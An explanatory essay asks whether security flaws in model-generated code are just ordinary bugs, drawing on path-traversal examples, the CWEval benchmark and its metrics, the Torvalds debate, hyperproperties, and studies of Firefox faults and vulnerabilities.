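# Are Security Flaws in Generated Code Just a Special Case of Ordinary Bugs?

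## Bugs, security flaws and how generated code is tested for each

Programmers who use language models to write software usually judge the code by running it. Public rankings of coding models are similarly based on how often a model's code passes tests of what it should do. But code can pass all of those tests and still contain a flaw that an attacker can exploit. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tried GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on 89 security-sensitive scenarios, and roughly 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable, as Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) recount in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*.

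Such models may not have been good enough at programming yet, in which case the flaws will disappear as they improve. Or avoiding security flaws may be a separate skill, which a model can lack even when its code works. Choosing between these views depends partly on what counts as a flaw and how one tests for it.

### Two kinds of defect

Shin and Williams, in *Can Fault Prediction Models and Metrics be Used for Vulnerability Prediction?*, quote definitions of faults and vulnerabilities. A fault, or ordinary bug, is an accidental condition that makes part of a program "fail to perform its required function". A calendar that drops appointments on 29 February has a fault. A vulnerability, or security flaw, is an error in the specification, development or configuration of software whose execution can violate a security policy. A security policy is a rule about who may do what, for instance that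 visitors to a website may not read its password file. The policy may be explicit or implicit, and most are implicit because nobody writes them down.

In *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?*, Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan define a vulnerability in nearly the same way, as one sort of software defect, but argue that it differs in kind from an ordinary bug. They describe an ordinary bug as missing or wrong functionality and a vulnerability as "too much" functionality. For example, a permissions setting that lets everyone in may suit most users very well until an attacker finds it. Shin and Williams make the same point with an error message that reveals more than it needs to about a system's inner workings. The two categories can overlap, however. Camilo and colleagues also mention the memory leak, a common bug in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, and which an attacker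 can exploit to crash the program.

Both definitions depend on a *specification*, a statement of what a program must do. It may be a long technical standard or a single sentence in a prompt. The following example shows what happens when a specification leaves something out.

### A function that unpacks an archive

An archive is one file that holds many others, each stored under a name such as `2024/beach.jpg`. Suppose the specification is "Write the files in this archive into this folder, keeping their subfolders." The Python function below does that.

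```python
import os, tarfile

def unpack(archive_path, folder):
    root = os.path.realpath(folder)
    with tarfile.open(archive_path) as archive:
        for entry in archive:
            if not entry.isfile():
                continue
            target = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, entry.name))
            # The missing check:
            # if os.path.commonpath([root, target]) != root:
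            #     raise ValueError("entry leaves the folder")
            os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(target), exist_ok=True)
            with open(target, "wb") as out:
                out.write(archive.extractfile(entry).read())
```

The function extracts an archive of holiday photographs correctly, so it passes functional tests, which run a program on ordinary inputs and compare the result with the intended one. But `../` in a file name means "one folder up". If the destination is `/home/ana/photos` and an entry is named `../.bashrc`, the function writes to `/home/ana/.bashrc`, a file of commands that many Linux systems run whenever Ana opens a terminal. Whoever made the archive can then run commands on Ana's computer. The function already works out where each file would go, as `target`, but it doesn't check whether that location is inside the destination folder. The `if` and `raise` below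 `target`, shown here as comments, would stop the function when it isn't.

This mistake, called path traversal, is CWE-22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software and hardware weakness that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A program has this weakness if it uses outside input to build a file path without making sure that the path stays inside its intended folder. The *CWE-22* entry also lists repairs that fail. One program deletes only the first `../` from a name, so an attacker writes it several times. Another accepts any path that begins with `/safe_dir/`, including `/safe_dir/../important.dat`, which leads outside that folder.

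People once disagreed about whether the unpacking function contains an error at all. When someone reported the same behaviour in Python's own archive library in August 2007, the Python developer v. Löwis (2007), in *tarfile and directory traversal vulnerability*, replied "I must admit I fail to see the bug" and asked for a specification that ruled such archives out. A few days later Gustäbel (2007), in *[issue1044] tarfile insecure pathname extraction*, concluded that the library "does nothing wrong", since it followed the published standards for archives and file names. Gustäbel added a warning to the documentation and changed the report's label from "security" to "behavior".

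That view did not last. In 2018 the security company Snyk disclosed the same weakness in thousands of projects, including some from HP, Amazon and Apache, under the name *Zip Slip Vulnerability*. In *PEP 706*, the proposal that changed Python, Viktorin (2023) acknowledges that the library behaved exactly as documented but calls this "beside the point", because programmers use the function without reading the warning. Since version 3.14, Python's own unpacking function has by default refused entries that would land outside the folder. The function above writes the files itself, so the new default does not protect it. The protective filter also had a flaw, which Tenable's *CVE-2025-4517* describes.

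The library met its specification throughout those years. Tests derived from such a specification cannot catch the flaw, however many there are. If the specification included the words "and never write outside the folder", the same code would violate it.

### Four outcomes

A generated program can work or fail, and it can be secure or insecure, and all four combinations occur. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, record each program under one of them. For the archive task they look like this:

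| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Works** | Unpacks normal archives and refuses the `../` entry | Unpacks normal archives and follows `../` out of the folder |
| **Fails** | Reports success without unpacking anything | Loses some of the files and still follows `../` |

The bottom left cell is a problem for anyone who tests only for security. A function that consists of the single line `return True` passes a test for writing files in the wrong place because it never writes a file. Liang and colleagues warn that a program that returns a constant, or drops the dangerous operation, may never reach the point where an attack could work. A model could therefore get a perfect score on such a test by writing useless code. More importantly, a training method that makes a model's code worse can appear to make it safer.

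For years, most test collections could not measure both whether code worked and whether it was secure. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) notes that most security datasets came without functional tests. The tasks in the popular functional benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, are so simple that there is hardly anything to attack, and nearly 100% of solutions count as secure.

### How CWEval tests both

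Much of the later evidence comes from *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that applies both kinds of test to the same program. It has 119 small programming tasks that cover 31 CWE types in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The model receives the start of a source file, which includes the libraries it may use, the function's name and inputs, and a comment on what the function should do. The model then writes the rest. The comment describes an operation that carries a security risk but does not mention security. An optional version of the prompts adds an instruction to write secure code. One task is the archive problem, in which the function must unpack a file into a given folder and return True if it worked and False if it did not.

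Each answer then goes through a functional test and a security test. The security test runs the program on an attack input built to trigger the one weakness the task is about, and checks whether harm results. It produces a result whether or not the program passed the functional test, so all four combinations of passing and failing can be observed.

Peng and colleagues also supply two reference solutions for every task. One passes the functional test but fails the security test, which confirms that the security test catches a working but insecure program. The other passes both tests, which shows that the task has a secure, working solution and that a model failing the security test did not face contradictory requirements.

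Deciding whether an attack succeeded takes more care than checking ordinary output. An unpacking function can safely handle a `../` entry by raising an error, returning False or skipping the entry. CWEval handles this variation with a hand-written check for each task. *DualGauge* (2025), another benchmark that tests both properties together, uses a language model to judge the program's behaviour against stated expectations.

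Passing tests still doesn't prove that code is correct or secure. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) call code that passes CWEval's functional test "functionally plausible" rather than correct. Liang and colleagues divided their security tests by method of attack, let models see some of them, and withheld the rest. Some programs that passed every visible functional and security test failed hidden ones.

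The archive task itself contains a small example of this. Sternfeld and colleagues print an answer from DeepSeek-Coder, an open model for code, that counts as secure. The code checks whether the target path begins with the same characters as the folder's path. If the folder is `/tmp/out`, an entry called `../out2/x` ends up in `/tmp/out2/x`, which passes the check because it also begins with `/tmp/out`. On Python versions before 3.14, an attacker could still write into a neighbouring folder.

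### Why not just scan the code?

The older and easier method is to use a static analyser, a tool that searches source code for insecure patterns without running it. For the archive flaw, CodeQL has a rule called *Arbitrary file write during tarfile extraction*, which looks for code that unpacks entries without validating their paths. Static analysis doesn't require anyone to invent an attack, and it can examine parts of a program that no test reaches.

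It is a poor measure, though, of how often models write insecure code. It can flag safe code, for instance when the program has already checked the path in a way that the tool does not recognise, and CodeQL's own rating for the precision of its archive rule is only "medium". Missed flaws are a bigger problem. Santos de Moura and colleagues report a comparison by the team behind SecurityEval, an earlier benchmark, in which CodeQL found the weakness in question in 18.46% of samples written by Copilot, while people reading the same code found it in 73.84%. The detector in another early benchmark, CyberSecEval, caught 79% of the cases that human reviewers had marked. With errors of that size, a difference between two models may only reflect how well each one's coding style matches the rules. Scanners also do not flag `return True`.

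### Counting the results

Models produce different code each time, so researchers draw several programs per task and estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Suppose a model writes *n* programs for each of *T* tasks. For task *i*, let *p* be the number that pass the functional test and *b* the number that pass both tests. CWEval's two scores are then

$$\text{func@}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-p_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right],\qquad \text{func-sec@}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-b_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

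The fraction is the chance that *k* programs, picked at random from the *n*, include no success. One minus that is the chance of at least one. Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, derived two further measures, the functionality-security gap and the conditional vulnerability rate (CVR):

$$\text{gap}(k)=\text{func@}k-\text{func-sec@}k$$

The CVR is the share of insecure programs among those that work:

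$$\text{CVR}=1-\frac{b}{p}$$

In the second formula, *p* and *b* are totals over any chosen group of tasks, such as all those about path traversal.

Take a single task and three invented models that write ten programs each.

| | Work | Work and are secure | func@1 | func-sec@1 | Gap at k = 1 | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
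| Model C | 10 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

At *k* = 1, the gap is the share of all programs that work but are insecure, which equals func@1 multiplied by the CVR. It therefore combines a model's skill at writing working code with its skill at making that code secure. Model B has half the gap of model A only because fewer of its programs work; its working programs are insecure just as often. Model C has the same gap as model A, although a smaller share of its working programs is insecure. Determining whether these are one skill or two requires both func@1 and the CVR.

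With five tries, model A is certain to produce a working program, because only two of its ten programs fail. Its func-sec@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78, so the gap shrinks from 0.6 with one try to 0.22 with five. The single-try score is closest to what a developer gets by accepting the first answer, while a large *k* shows whether the model can produce a secure solution at all.

Weak tests can make the measured gap too small or too large. If the security test misses an attack, some insecure programs count as secure, which shrinks the gap. If the functional test is too easy, the gap includes some programs that do not work, which inflates it.

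### Looking inside the model

All of these measures judge the finished code, but researchers can also study the model's internal computation before it writes any. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for that token's position, called the *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers. Sternfeld and colleagues, for example, take the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and train one probe to predict whether the coming program will work, and another to predict whether it will both work and be secure. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test for use with *steering*, in which they add a chosen list of numbers to the hidden states while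 the model is writing and see whether the code changes.

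## Three answers to the question and the arguments for each

Programmers and software researchers were arguing about how security flaws relate to ordinary bugs long before language models wrote code. On the *just-bugs view*, security flaws are ordinary bugs with worse consequences, so a better programmer makes fewer of both. On the *separate-kind view*, avoiding security flaws takes knowledge and habits that a person or a model can lack and still write code that works. On the *case-by-case view*, the answer depends on the flaw. Programmers may be able to avoid one type just by being careful, but need to have heard of another type to avoid it.

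### Torvalds and the just-bugs view

The best-known defender of the just-bugs view is Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads development of its kernel, the core of the operating system. In July 2008 someone on the kernel's mailing list accused the developers of covering up the security impact of the bugs they fixed. Torvalds (2008), in *Linux 2.6.25.10*, replied that he considered security bugs just "normal bugs" and saw no reason to track or announce them separately. Later that day he added that a security hole was no more special than a "random spectacular crash due to bad locking". Locking is the mechanism that stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. He thought ordinary bugs mattered far more, because there were so many more of them.

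Torvalds has held to this ever since. Kerner (2015) reported in *Linus Torvalds Talks Linux Security at LinuxCon* that, at a conference in Seattle, he called most of the kernel's security problems "completely stupid bugs" that some clever person had found a way to exploit. Two years later the developer Kees Cook proposed a protection that could halt a program, or the whole machine, when the kernel copied memory it was not supposed to copy. In *usercopy whitelisting for v4.15-rc1*, Torvalds (2017) told security people to repeat "security problems are just bugs". He wanted such protections to report what they caught before they stopped anything, so that developers could find and fix the underlying mistake.

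By May 2026 the kernel's security team was receiving a very large number of reports from automated tools, and Torvalds proposed sending every bug found with ordinary AI tools straight to the public lists. "Bugs are bugs", he wrote, in a message that Tarreau (2026) quotes in *Documentation: security-bugs*. Tarreau, who was drafting new guidance for bug reporters, mostly agreed. The team had received up to three reports of the same issue within two days, so such discoveries were rarely secret. The kernel's guidance on *Security bugs* now tells reporters to treat anything they found with AI assistance as public.

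Much of this is about how to handle security bugs, and people can reject Torvalds's advice without disputing where the bugs come from. *Linus - Linux and Security*, a reply on the security site DShield, objects that security staff have to respond to a security bug, and that if developers fix one silently, perhaps only an attacker will notice. Donenfeld (2017), answering Torvalds in the thread on Cook's protection, explained that security people rate a bug by how useful it is to an attacker, from harmless, to crashing the system, to running the attacker's own code. Both points concern the consequences of bugs, which can differ greatly even when the bugs come from the same kind of mistake.

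For language models, the cause of a flaw is what matters, and Torvalds has a more telling observation about that. When his critic asked why developers could not at least label security fixes, he answered that quite often they don't realise that a bug could have been a security issue. The kernel's policy on *CVEs*, the catalogue numbers that identify publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in particular products, rests on the same experience. According to the policy, "almost any bug might be exploitable" at the kernel's level of the system, and the people fixing a bug may not notice that it is. The responsible team therefore assigns CVE numbers very liberally. If experts cannot tell which of the bugs they have just fixed were vulnerabilities, the mistakes must look much alike.

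That evidence comes from the kernel, though, which is unusual software. It has full control over the machine, and most of it is written in C, where a memory-handling mistake can let an attacker take over. The same mistake in a script that draws charts on its author's own laptop will usually only produce a faulty chart.

### The same slips

Two famous flaws from 2014 show how ordinary the mistake behind a security disaster can be. The first was in Apple's code for encrypted connections. When a browser connects to a bank, it has to check a digital signature that proves the other computer really belongs to the bank. Apple's function worked through the check step by step and jumped to a label called `fail` if any step returned an error. One line appeared twice:

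```c
if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.update(&hashCtx, &signedParams)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.final(&hashCtx, &hashOut)) != 0)
    goto fail;
```

In C, an `if` without braces governs only the next statement, so the second `goto fail` runs every time, regardless of its indentation. It skips the remaining steps, including the check of the signature itself, and because `err` is still 0, meaning "no error", the function reports success. Anyone able to intercept the connection could pose as the bank. The mistake itself has nothing to do with security, since the same duplicated line in a photo editor might have skipped a colour correction.

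Heartbleed was a missing check in OpenSSL, a library that a large share of the world's web servers used for encryption. To test whether a connection was still alive, one computer could send another a short message and a number stating the message's length, and the other would send the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the actual length. If a sender supplied one byte and claimed 64 kilobytes, the server filled the rest of its reply with whatever lay next in its memory, which could include passwords and private keys.

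The published standard for these messages requires the receiver to discard any whose stated length is too large. So Heartbleed, unlike the flaw in Python's archive library, was a plain failure to follow the standard.

Off-by-one errors, in which a loop runs once too often or once too seldom, can also cause either ordinary bugs or security flaws. A loop that stops early can leave the last customer out of a report, while one that runs a step too far when copying a stranger's message into a fixed space in memory overwrites whatever comes after that space. Shin and Williams give a general reason to expect this overlap. Faults and vulnerabilities both come from human mistakes, which are often associated with complicated code and with changes to code. Someone who makes fewer mistakes should therefore produce fewer defects of both kinds.

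### The argument from a complete specification

A more abstract argument for the just-bugs view needs no evidence about slips at all. Let *F* stand for everything a program's users want it to do and *P* for the security policy it must respect. A complete specification contains both, so a program is correct only if it satisfies

$$F \wedge P.$$

A vulnerability violates *P* by definition, so it also violates the complete specification and is a failure of correctness. The argument is valid, and in this sense security flaws are a special case of bugs.

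It shows little about skill, however. A complete marking scheme for essays would cover spelling and reasoning, and every spelling mistake would count as a failure to write a good essay. A student can still learn to spell without learning to reason. Likewise, a model can get better at *F* without getting better at *P*, even though both belong to one specification.

Whoever writes *P* also has to decide which side effects could do harm. Adding the clause "and do nothing else" would rule out too much, because programs take time, use memory, write temporary files and keep logs. That decision takes security knowledge, and the dispute is over whether such knowledge is separate from knowledge of ordinary bugs.

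Even written security policies leave gaps. In 2026 the Linux kernel's developers published *The Linux Kernel threat model*, which describes what the kernel protects and against whom. It describes the kernel as giving local users "a fair share" of the machine's resources. Askar Safin pointed out that a *scheduler*, the component that divides processor time between programs, would then have a security bug whenever it was not fair enough, which was surely not the intention. The kernel developer Greg KH (2026) replied in *Documentation: security-bugs*, "Within reason of course, please use your best judgement", so programmers who follow the policy must still decide for themselves how to apply it.

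### Too little and too much

Defenders of the separate-kind view start from Camilo and colleagues' contrast between missing and "too much" functionality. Let *R* be the behaviour that users require and *A* the program's actual behaviour. On this view, ordinary bugs lie in *R* \ *A*, the required behaviour that the program lacks, while vulnerabilities lie in *A* \ *R*, the behaviour it has that users don't require. The unpacking function does everything in *R*, but it can also write to Ana's home folder, which is in *A* \ *R*.

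A tester can find missing features by trying each one on the list of requirements, but no such list exists for unwanted behaviour. Camilo and colleagues say vulnerabilities concern what a system should *prevent*, beyond what the customer requires, and customers seldom ask for prevention. Shin and Williams add that normal use exposes faults, whereas attackers go looking for vulnerabilities. Finding vulnerabilities before attackers do therefore requires thinking like an attacker, which Shin and Williams believe takes special security skills.

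Defenders of the just-bugs view can answer that "too much" and "too little" are two descriptions of the same defect. The unpacking function does too much by writing outside the folder because it does too little to check the entry and refuse it. Heartbleed likewise sent too much memory because a check was missing. In these cases, the distinction depends on whether someone thought to list the refusal as a required feature.

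This answer works well once someone has pointed out the defect, but less well before the function is written, because the programmer has to think of the refusal without help from the list.

### One input in a million

A second argument for the separate-kind view is about how often a defect shows itself. For an ordinary bug, what matters is roughly the failure rate over the inputs that people actually use. If *D* is the distribution of those inputs, then

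$$\text{failure rate}=\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\text{the program fails on } x].$$

Security is a stricter requirement than a low failure rate, because a failure rate is an average and security depends on the worst case. The program must do no harm on any input that an attacker could supply.

Suppose a program fails on one input in a million, and a tester tries 1,000 inputs drawn at random from ordinary use. The chance that the tester sees no failure is

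$$(1-10^{-6})^{1000}\approx 0.999.$$

The tester would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. Users might never report it either. If people run the program 10,000 times a day, the fault appears about once in a hundred days, and whoever encounters it may just try again. An attacker who knows the input uses it every time, so the program fails on every attempt.

Partial repairs also affect reliability and security differently. Suppose a program has ten separate faults, each triggered by one input in a million. Repairing nine of them cuts the failure rate by 90%, but an attacker can still use the tenth if it is exploitable.

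Torvalds has conceded part of this argument, that ordinary use weeds out the common failures and leaves the rare ones. In a message about hardening, the practice of making bugs harder to exploit, he guessed that a bad memory access would most likely sit in "some really rare and nasty case, or we would have found it already". But he wrote that when a protection trips on a user's machine, the cause is practically always a hidden bug and not an attack, so halting the program punishes the user for someone else's mistake.

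This argument is weaker when an attacker can only guess, because the attacker then has the same odds as the random tester. The kernel's threat model excludes attacks that need an unrealistic number of attempts, such as billions, because ordinary monitoring would detect them long before they succeeded. It also excludes attacks that cost far more than the attacker could gain. The worst case matters most when an attacker can work out the harmful input, for instance by reading the code or by knowing the `../` trick.

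A good programmer does not rely on random tests. Someone who reasons about every possible length of a message will write the check that OpenSSL lacked, for the sake of correctness alone, and a proof that covers all inputs rules out even a one-in-a-million exception. The numbers show that testing on ordinary inputs is a poor way to find security flaws, and hence a poor way to learn to avoid them, but they don't show whether the underlying skill is different. A programmer who gets most feedback from tests and satisfied users could become very good at handling typical inputs while hardly improving on the worst case.

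### Secrets that no single run gives away

Some security requirements pose a problem that even a test of every input, one at a time, would not solve. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a program by the set *T* of all its possible runs. They call a run a *trace*, meaning the sequence of states that the program passes through. A *trace property* is a set *P* of acceptable traces, and the program has the property if all of its traces are acceptable:

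$$T \subseteq P.$$

For many security rules, one can judge each run by itself. The paper's example is a rule that a system may not write to the network after it has read from a file. The rule "never write outside the folder" also qualifies, since a single run that writes outside the folder proves a violation.

Secrecy is different. *Noninterference* is the requirement that whatever users with a high clearance do, users with a low clearance see no effect of it. Suppose a low-clearance user sees the number 1 on the screen. Nobody can say from that run alone whether the system leaked anything. It depends on what the user would have seen if the high-clearance users had done nothing, and that is a different run. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a *hyperproperty* as a set **H** of acceptable *sets* of traces. The program satisfies it if its whole set of runs is one of them:

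$$T \in \mathbf{H}.$$

Suppose a login page answers failed attempts with either "Unknown user" or "Wrong password". Both messages are correct and helpful. But a visitor who tries the names `ana` and `bob` learns from the difference between the two runs that Ana has an account and Bob does not. On a site for people with a particular illness, Ana may want to hide that.

A programmer who turns a specification into code usually has to settle choices that the specification leaves open. Computer scientists call the result a *refinement* if the specification permits everything it can do, so that its set of runs *T′* is a subset of the specification's set *T*. A refinement can violate a hyperproperty that the specification satisfies, but it always preserves a trace property *P*, because if *T* is a subset of *P*, then so is *T′*.

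Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit *h*. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret.

| | Possible outputs if *h* = 0 | Possible outputs if *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original system** | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| **Refinement that always outputs *h*** | 0 | 1 |

The original system obeys the policy, since both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. The refinement only ever does things that the original could have done, and it publishes the secret every time. If the functional requirement was "output 0 or 1", both systems meet it perfectly. (The policy is a weak one. If the original system chose among its three options with equal probability, its output would match the secret two times in three.)

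Writing code from a prompt involves the same kind of choice. The prompt "Show an error message when a login fails" permits both of the messages above, or a single message in all cases. A model can choose an option that passes every functional test but reveals the secret.

Much of the reply comes from Clarkson and Schneider's own results. Some secrecy requirements do survive refinement, because whenever they hold for a set of runs, they also hold for every subset of it. One is *observational determinism*, which requires that any two runs that look the same to a low-clearance user at the start continue to look the same. Removing runs cannot create a pair that breaks this rule. The rule is stricter than the policy in the example, and the original system would have violated it too, since that system can output either 0 or 1 from the same start.

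Secrecy requirements also don't always need special methods. For observational determinism, a tester can run two copies of a program side by side, with the same public inputs and different secrets, and check that the public outputs agree. This agreement is an ordinary trace property of the *combined* program. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that if at most *k* partial runs are always enough to expose a violation, one can check the requirement as a property of *k* copies running together. To detect the login leak, a tester only has to try two names and compare the messages.

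The distinction between trace properties and hyperproperties also doesn't match the distinction between function and security. Access control is a security requirement, but it is a trace property. A requirement that the average response time over all runs stay below one second is a hyperproperty, and a customer may want it with no attacker in mind. So the theory does not show that security requirements are always a separate kind of requirement. It does explain why an important group of security flaws, those that leak information, can escape any test that examines one run at a time, so a programmer has to know that comparing runs is worthwhile.

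### It depends on the flaw

The case-by-case view accepts this mixed result as it is and sorts flaws by whether a functional specification would ever mention them. Three examples show how much the answers can differ.

An *out-of-bounds read*, in which a program reads past the end of a list or a block of memory, is close to an ordinary bug. Heartbleed was a flaw of this type. A specification may not mention memory, but it defines the correct output, and data from past the end of the list isn't part of that output. The program may also crash. A functional test with an edge-case input, such as an empty list or a message of the maximum length, has a fair chance of exposing the mistake, and a programmer who only wants the right answer has a reason to avoid it.

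*Log injection* is less like an ordinary bug. Suppose a program must record the name typed at each failed login, one entry per line. An attacker types a name that contains a line break, followed by text such as "Successful login for admin". The log now has a forged entry that looks like any other. The program did what it was supposed to do, since it recorded the name exactly as typed. A very careful specification might say how to handle line breaks, and then a functional test could catch the flaw. Most specifications would not, because people's names do not contain line breaks. To foresee the flaw, the programmer has to imagine someone who wants to mislead the person reading the log.

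The functional specification doesn't help a programmer avoid a *weak cipher*. If a program must encrypt files and decrypt them again, a functional test encrypts a file, decrypts it and compares the result with the original. DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s, passes that test for every file. But DES has only 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 quadrillion, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in less than three days by trying them in turn. No input makes the program malfunction, so the argument about one input in a million does not apply. The program became insecure without any change to its code, because attackers got faster computers, so avoiding this flaw requires knowing a fact about the outside world.

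| | Would a functional specification mention it? | Could a functional test reveal it? | What a programmer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out-of-bounds read** | Indirectly, by stating the right output | Often, with inputs at the edge | Care with lengths and positions |
| **Log injection** | Rarely | Only if someone thinks of a line break | An idea of what an attacker might type |
| **Weak cipher** | Only if it names the permitted ciphers | No | Knowledge of which ciphers people can break |

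Under the kernel's threat model, a mistake of any type is a vulnerability only if it lets someone cross a boundary that the kernel is meant to enforce. If a maliciously built disk image crashes the kernel, that is a regular bug, because attaching a disk already requires an administrator's privileges and administrators are responsible for what they attach. A very similar mistake in code that reads messages from strangers on the internet could be a serious vulnerability. Theodore Tso, another kernel developer, made the same point in the 2008 argument. His example was a bug that lets ordinary users take over a machine, which he considered irrelevant to security on a computing cluster with no connection to the internet.

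Defenders of the just-bugs view welcome this because the same mistake can be either an ordinary bug or a security flaw. But it also means that the programmer must know what separates the two to decide which mistakes cannot be allowed to happen.

The case-by-case view can fit any result after the fact. Testing it properly requires ranking the flaws in advance by how much skill at writing working code should help prevent them. That skill should help most against out-of-bounds reads, less against log injection and least against weak ciphers.

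### Where the views make different predictions

Definitions and examples cannot advance the argument further, because all three views are consistent with nearly everything above. The views differ on what happens when a programmer or a model improves, and they make different predictions on four questions that researchers can investigate.

| | Just bugs | Separate kind | Case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
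| **Do bugs and vulnerabilities occur in the same places?** | Yes, the buggiest code is also the most vulnerable | Only loosely | Yes for memory errors, less so for flaws of design or knowledge |
| **Do they decline together as models improve?** | Yes, and working programs become safer | Working programs stay about as insecure as before | Some weaknesses fade and others persist |
| **Does a model represent them in the same way?** | Yes, as one judgement of quality | No, as two distinguishable properties | With an overlap that varies by weakness |
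| **Does changing one change the other?** | Yes, in the same direction | Not necessarily | It depends on the repair |

The oldest question is whether vulnerabilities occur in the same places as other bugs, and researchers have studied it in the code of the Firefox and Chromium browsers. If the same mistakes cause both kinds of defect, a file with many bugs should have many vulnerabilities. But a correlation alone is weak support for the just-bugs view, because longer files have more of both. It counts against the separate-kind view only if bugs predict vulnerabilities better than a file's size and the amount of change to it do.

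The measure to watch for improvement is the conditional vulnerability rate, which is the share of working programs that are insecure. Suppose a new model raises func@1 from 0.4 to 0.9, and half of the old model's working programs were insecure. If that share stays at one half, func-sec@1 still rises from 0.2 to 0.45, even though the working programs are no safer than before. If the share falls to one tenth, func-sec@1 reaches 0.81. The just-bugs view predicts only the second outcome, but func-sec@1 rises in both, so a rise in func-sec@1 alone is consistent with every view.

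Even a falling rate of security flaws would leave some doubt about whether they are just ordinary bugs. Children get better at both arithmetic and reading as they go through school, but these are separate skills. Larger models with more training might likewise learn about ciphers and loops at the same time, from different parts of their data. The case-by-case view offers a sharper test because it predicts that the rate will fall soonest for the weaknesses that most resemble ordinary mistakes.

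Looking inside the model is one way to test the three views. If the just-bugs view is right, a probe trained only to tell working programs from broken ones should also do well at telling secure programs from insecure ones. This test should use only working programs, because otherwise the probe could succeed by recognising the broken ones. If the separate-kind view is right, the same probe should do little better than chance, while a second probe trained on security should succeed. A mixed result, in which the first probe detects out-of-bounds reads but not weak ciphers, would favour the case-by-case view.

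The most direct test is to train or steer a model and see what changes. If security is part of general programming skill, pushing the model towards secure code should leave its code working at least as well as before, and pushing it towards correct code should make that code safer. If security and correctness are separate, researchers should be able to change either without changing the other. The separate-kind view also allows for a conflict between them, in which the model writes safer code that works less often. Such a loss is hard to explain on the just-bugs view, unless the training was crude enough to damage the model in general.

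On the case-by-case view, whether fixing a security flaw also makes a program more correct depends on the repair. A bounds check makes a program both safer and more correct. Replacing DES with a modern cipher doesn't change what a self-contained program does, but it breaks a program that has to exchange files with an old system that supports only DES. A filter that rejects every name with an unusual character keeps forged entries out of the log, but it also rejects legitimate names such as O'Brien.

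## Whether bugs and vulnerabilities occur in the same human-written code

On the just-bugs view, the buggiest files should also be the most vulnerable. Browser projects publish records of both kinds of defect and their repairs, so researchers can test this by counting the files changed in each repair as faulty or vulnerable. Two such studies reached nearly opposite conclusions. Shin and Williams studied Firefox and judged that a model built to predict ordinary faults could replace one built to predict vulnerabilities. Camilo and colleagues studied Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and called bugs and vulnerabilities "empirically dissimilar groups".

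### Firefox

Shin and Williams counted the faults that people reported between the releases of Firefox 2.0 and 3.0. They took vulnerabilities from Mozilla's security advisories for version 2.0 and its updates. The 11,051 source files divide as follows:

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | 294 | 1,967 | 2,261 |
| **Not faulty** | 69 | 8,721 | 8,790 |
| **Total** | 363 | 10,688 | 11,051 |

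About 80% of the vulnerable files also had an ordinary fault, compared with 20% of all files. Of the files with an ordinary fault, 13% were vulnerable, while only 0.8% of the files without one were.

Shin and Williams then asked whether someone who knew only where the faults were could predict where the vulnerabilities would be. They described each file by a set of measurements: its length and complexity, how much developers had changed it in the past year, and how many faults it had in the previous release. *Logistic regression* turns such measurements, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, into a probability:

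$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_nx_n)}}$$

Training sets the weights *β* so that *p* is high for the files the model is meant to find. Shin and Williams trained one model to find faulty files and another to find vulnerable ones. They trained each model on nine tenths of the files and tested it on the remaining tenth. A model flagged a file if *p* was above 0.5.

The fault model flagged a third of all files, including 92% of the vulnerable ones (its *recall*). Only 9% of the files it flagged were vulnerable (its *precision*). The dedicated model flagged fewer files and had a recall of 84% and a precision of 12%. Both measures depend on how readily a model flags files, so it is fairer to compare the two models at the same recall. In a later version of the analysis, both had a recall of 83%, with precisions of 11% for the fault model and 12% for the dedicated one, so training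 on actual vulnerabilities made almost no difference.

A precision of 9% sounds like failure, but it follows mostly from how rare vulnerable files are:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{share of files that are vulnerable}\times\text{recall}}{\text{share of files flagged}}=\frac{0.033\times 0.92}{0.33}\approx 0.09$$

A model that flags a third of these files can have a precision of at most 10%, even if it flags every vulnerable one. Shin and Williams tested the effect of rarity by relabelling randomly chosen faulty files as fault-free until faulty files were as rare as vulnerable ones. The precision of fault prediction then fell sharply, and the vulnerability model did better than the fault model on every measure.

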